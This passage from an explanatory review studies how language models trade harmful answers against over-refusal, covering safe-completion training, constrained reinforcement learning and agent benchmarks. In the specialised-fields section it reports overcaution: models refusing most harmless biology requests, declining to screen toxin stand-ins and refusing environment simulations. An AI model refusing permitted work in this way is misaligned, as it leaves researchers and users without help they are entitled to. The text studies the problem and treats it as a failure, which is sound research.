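Across the 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Qwen-2.5-7B did better than Llama-3-8B on both, so a model can have a rate of harmful answers as low as Llama's without refusing as often. But comparisons between models can't show what would happen if a developer made one model stricter. Better training can lower both rates, so differences in training between models may hide a trade-off within each one.

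*RISA* (2026) describes a method for correcting refusals after training. Raising the refusal threshold slightly reduced over-refusal in some cases, but could also let through more harmful answers.

Recent commercial models rarely refuse harmless requests in their developers' general tests. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on one of Anthropic's 2025 models, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, compared with 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

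The rates can be much higher in specialised fields:

- **Biology research:** in *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless requests 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 41.7% of the time. The test had only 12 such requests, each repeated five times.
- **Screening for toxins:** *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless items. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 57 of the toxin items and 37 of the harmless ones. Screening is itself a safety task, so a refusal here could leave a danger undetected.
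- **Simulating environments:** four Claude models refused between 41% and 80% of the items in *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models can simulate an environment in text. Nearly all the refusals cited restrictions on cyber content.

Whether a model refuses can depend more on a request's wording than on its content. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was asked to choose between a gamble and a certain outcome. On one task, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the certain outcome came first.

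Some of this caution is deliberate. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because of its greater cyber capabilities, and accepted that its classifiers, separate programs that screen requests, would block some harmless uses. A wide margin may be justified if misuse would be very harmful, but the refusal rate on everyday requests is a poor measure of how much it hinders biologists or security researchers.

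Neither these results on commercial models nor several experiments on training data come from tests of a limit on expected cost. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), two models trained on examples of refusals resisted over 90% of toxic requests, but safety training also raised refusals of requests that only looked toxic to above 20%. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports a case in which refusals on a harmless test rose from 10% to 67% even though safety training included ordinary harmless examples. Harmless examples that resembled the dangerous ones gave a better balance. A developer can therefore reduce some over-refusal by improving the examples, without deciding to accept more harm.

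### Judging the answer instead of the request

A model can give general information and leave out dangerous details instead of refusing or fully complying. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained models to do this. In one example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. GPT-5, trained with the new method, withheld the figures but suggested relevant safety standards and manufacturers' data.

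During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and its reward is h × s. A refusal can earn some helpfulness by explaining itself or suggesting safe alternatives. For the fireworks question, the scores might be:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
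| General guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Guidance with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The method gives no reward for a severe violation, but it can reward a mild one more than a perfectly safe answer, as in the last row, so it does not limit expected cost. The average reward can also hide rare severe violations, just as average cost can. The method encourages a middle course, but it still trades harm against helpfulness.

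To test it, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one to refuse unsafe requests and one to give safe completions. They used about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and about as safe on the others. On a scale from 1 to 4, its safe answers were slightly more helpful than the refusal model's on harmless and ambiguous requests, and more than one point more helpful on malicious ones.

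The gain on malicious requests is partly due to the scoring scale, which gives 1 point to a bare refusal and up to 3 to a refusal that offers useful alternatives. Ratings from human reviewers who didn't see OpenAI's policy provide a useful check. On 2,000 requests, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

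The unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence for the method itself. In that experiment, severe failures also made up a smaller share of the unsafe answers. Counting harmful answers would not show this improvement, just as counting contacts would not distinguish a light contact from a collision.

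### Limiting harm and refusals together

Developers often train language models with GRPO, an algorithm that generates several answers to each request and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found that GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group of answers complicates adding a multiplier.

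Suppose a model gives two answers to a harmful request, one with a 0.2 probability of being harmful and the other with a 0.6 probability, and the reward is 1 minus that probability. Subtracting a penalty of the same probability times a multiplier λ makes the reward 1 − (1 + λ) × probability. At λ = 0 the rewards are 0.8 and 0.4. At λ = 4 they are 0 and −2, a gap five times as large. GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, which gives +1 and −1 in both cases, so raising the multiplier has no effect. Girgis and colleagues fix this by rescaling the reward and the cost separately before applying the multiplier. In tests on a grid world, driving and mathematical reasoning, their method kept to the limits better, with equal or better task performance.

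Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, applied limits to a small model that answers questions about images and text. One limit applied to the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests, and another, of 10%, to the rate of refusals of harmless ones. A separate scoring model estimated both rates during training. Han then varied the limit on harm and tested the results on 1,037 new harmful requests and 100 new harmless ones:

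| Limit on harm | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 4% | 0 |
| 20% | 12.0% | 2% | 0 |
| 10% | 7.6% | 3% | 1.42 |
| 5% | 6.5% | 3% | 3.78 |

These results concern a limit on expected cost. The 20% limit was slack by the end of training and made almost no difference. The stricter limits reduced harm with no visible increase in over-refusal, and accuracy on a general test of image questions stayed about the same. However, the 3% over-refusal rate represents three refusals in 100 requests, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. Every row except those for the 10% limit and no limit also comes from a single training run. When Han repeated those two settings, the limit reduced harmful answers by 4.6 and 5.7 percentage points in two pairs of runs but only 0.2 in the third.

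For comparison, Han prompted the original model to decline harmful requests. This reduced harmful answers to 5.0% without any training, but the model also refused 25% of the harmless requests.

Scoring errors shift the limit that training enforces. If the scoring model overstates a rate by b, a multiplier that settles between zero and its cap holds the true rate at the limit minus b. With another scoring model that Han tested, the measured refusal rate was 18% when the true rate was 2%, an overstatement of 16 points. Meeting a limit of 10% would have required a true rate of −6%, which is impossible, so the multiplier on refusals kept rising and worked against the limit on harm.

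Han corrected the scores with a few hundred labelled answers. With the separate rescaling from Girgis and colleagues, this correction cut harmful answers to an average of 4.8% over three runs, compared with 7.6% with uncorrected scores and 8.9% under ordinary GRPO with no limit. Refusals of the 100 harmless requests averaged 4.0%, compared with 1.3% under ordinary GRPO, so reducing harmful answers may have made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. On a larger set of 400, the corrected method refused at most 2%.

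Whether a model meets its limit also depends on who judges the answers. For the model trained with a limit of 10%, a judge that read only the text rated 7.6% of answers harmful, while a judge that also saw the images rated 15.0% harmful. Both found less harm under stricter limits, so there is better evidence that stricter limits reduce harm than that they keep it to the stated percentage.

### Agents that use tools

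An agent that sends emails or changes files can cause harm through its actions as well as its words, and it can avoid harm by not doing the task. *AgentBoundary* (2026) therefore separately scores whether the agent completes the authorised task, whether it attempts a forbidden action, and whether it gives up when it could have finished safely. The designer sets an acceptable rate of unsafe actions, and over-refusal counts as a failure to do the task.

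Researchers have also begun to train agents under such limits. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robots that follow written instructions, raising a multiplier when their average safety cost exceeds a limit. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applies the method of Girgis and colleagues to agents that make clinical decisions. It first removes actions that are inadmissible in the patient's current situation, then uses multipliers for the remaining safety requirements. The multipliers offer no hard guarantee that the agent will meet those requirements, so the benchmark reports the level of safety the agent reaches.
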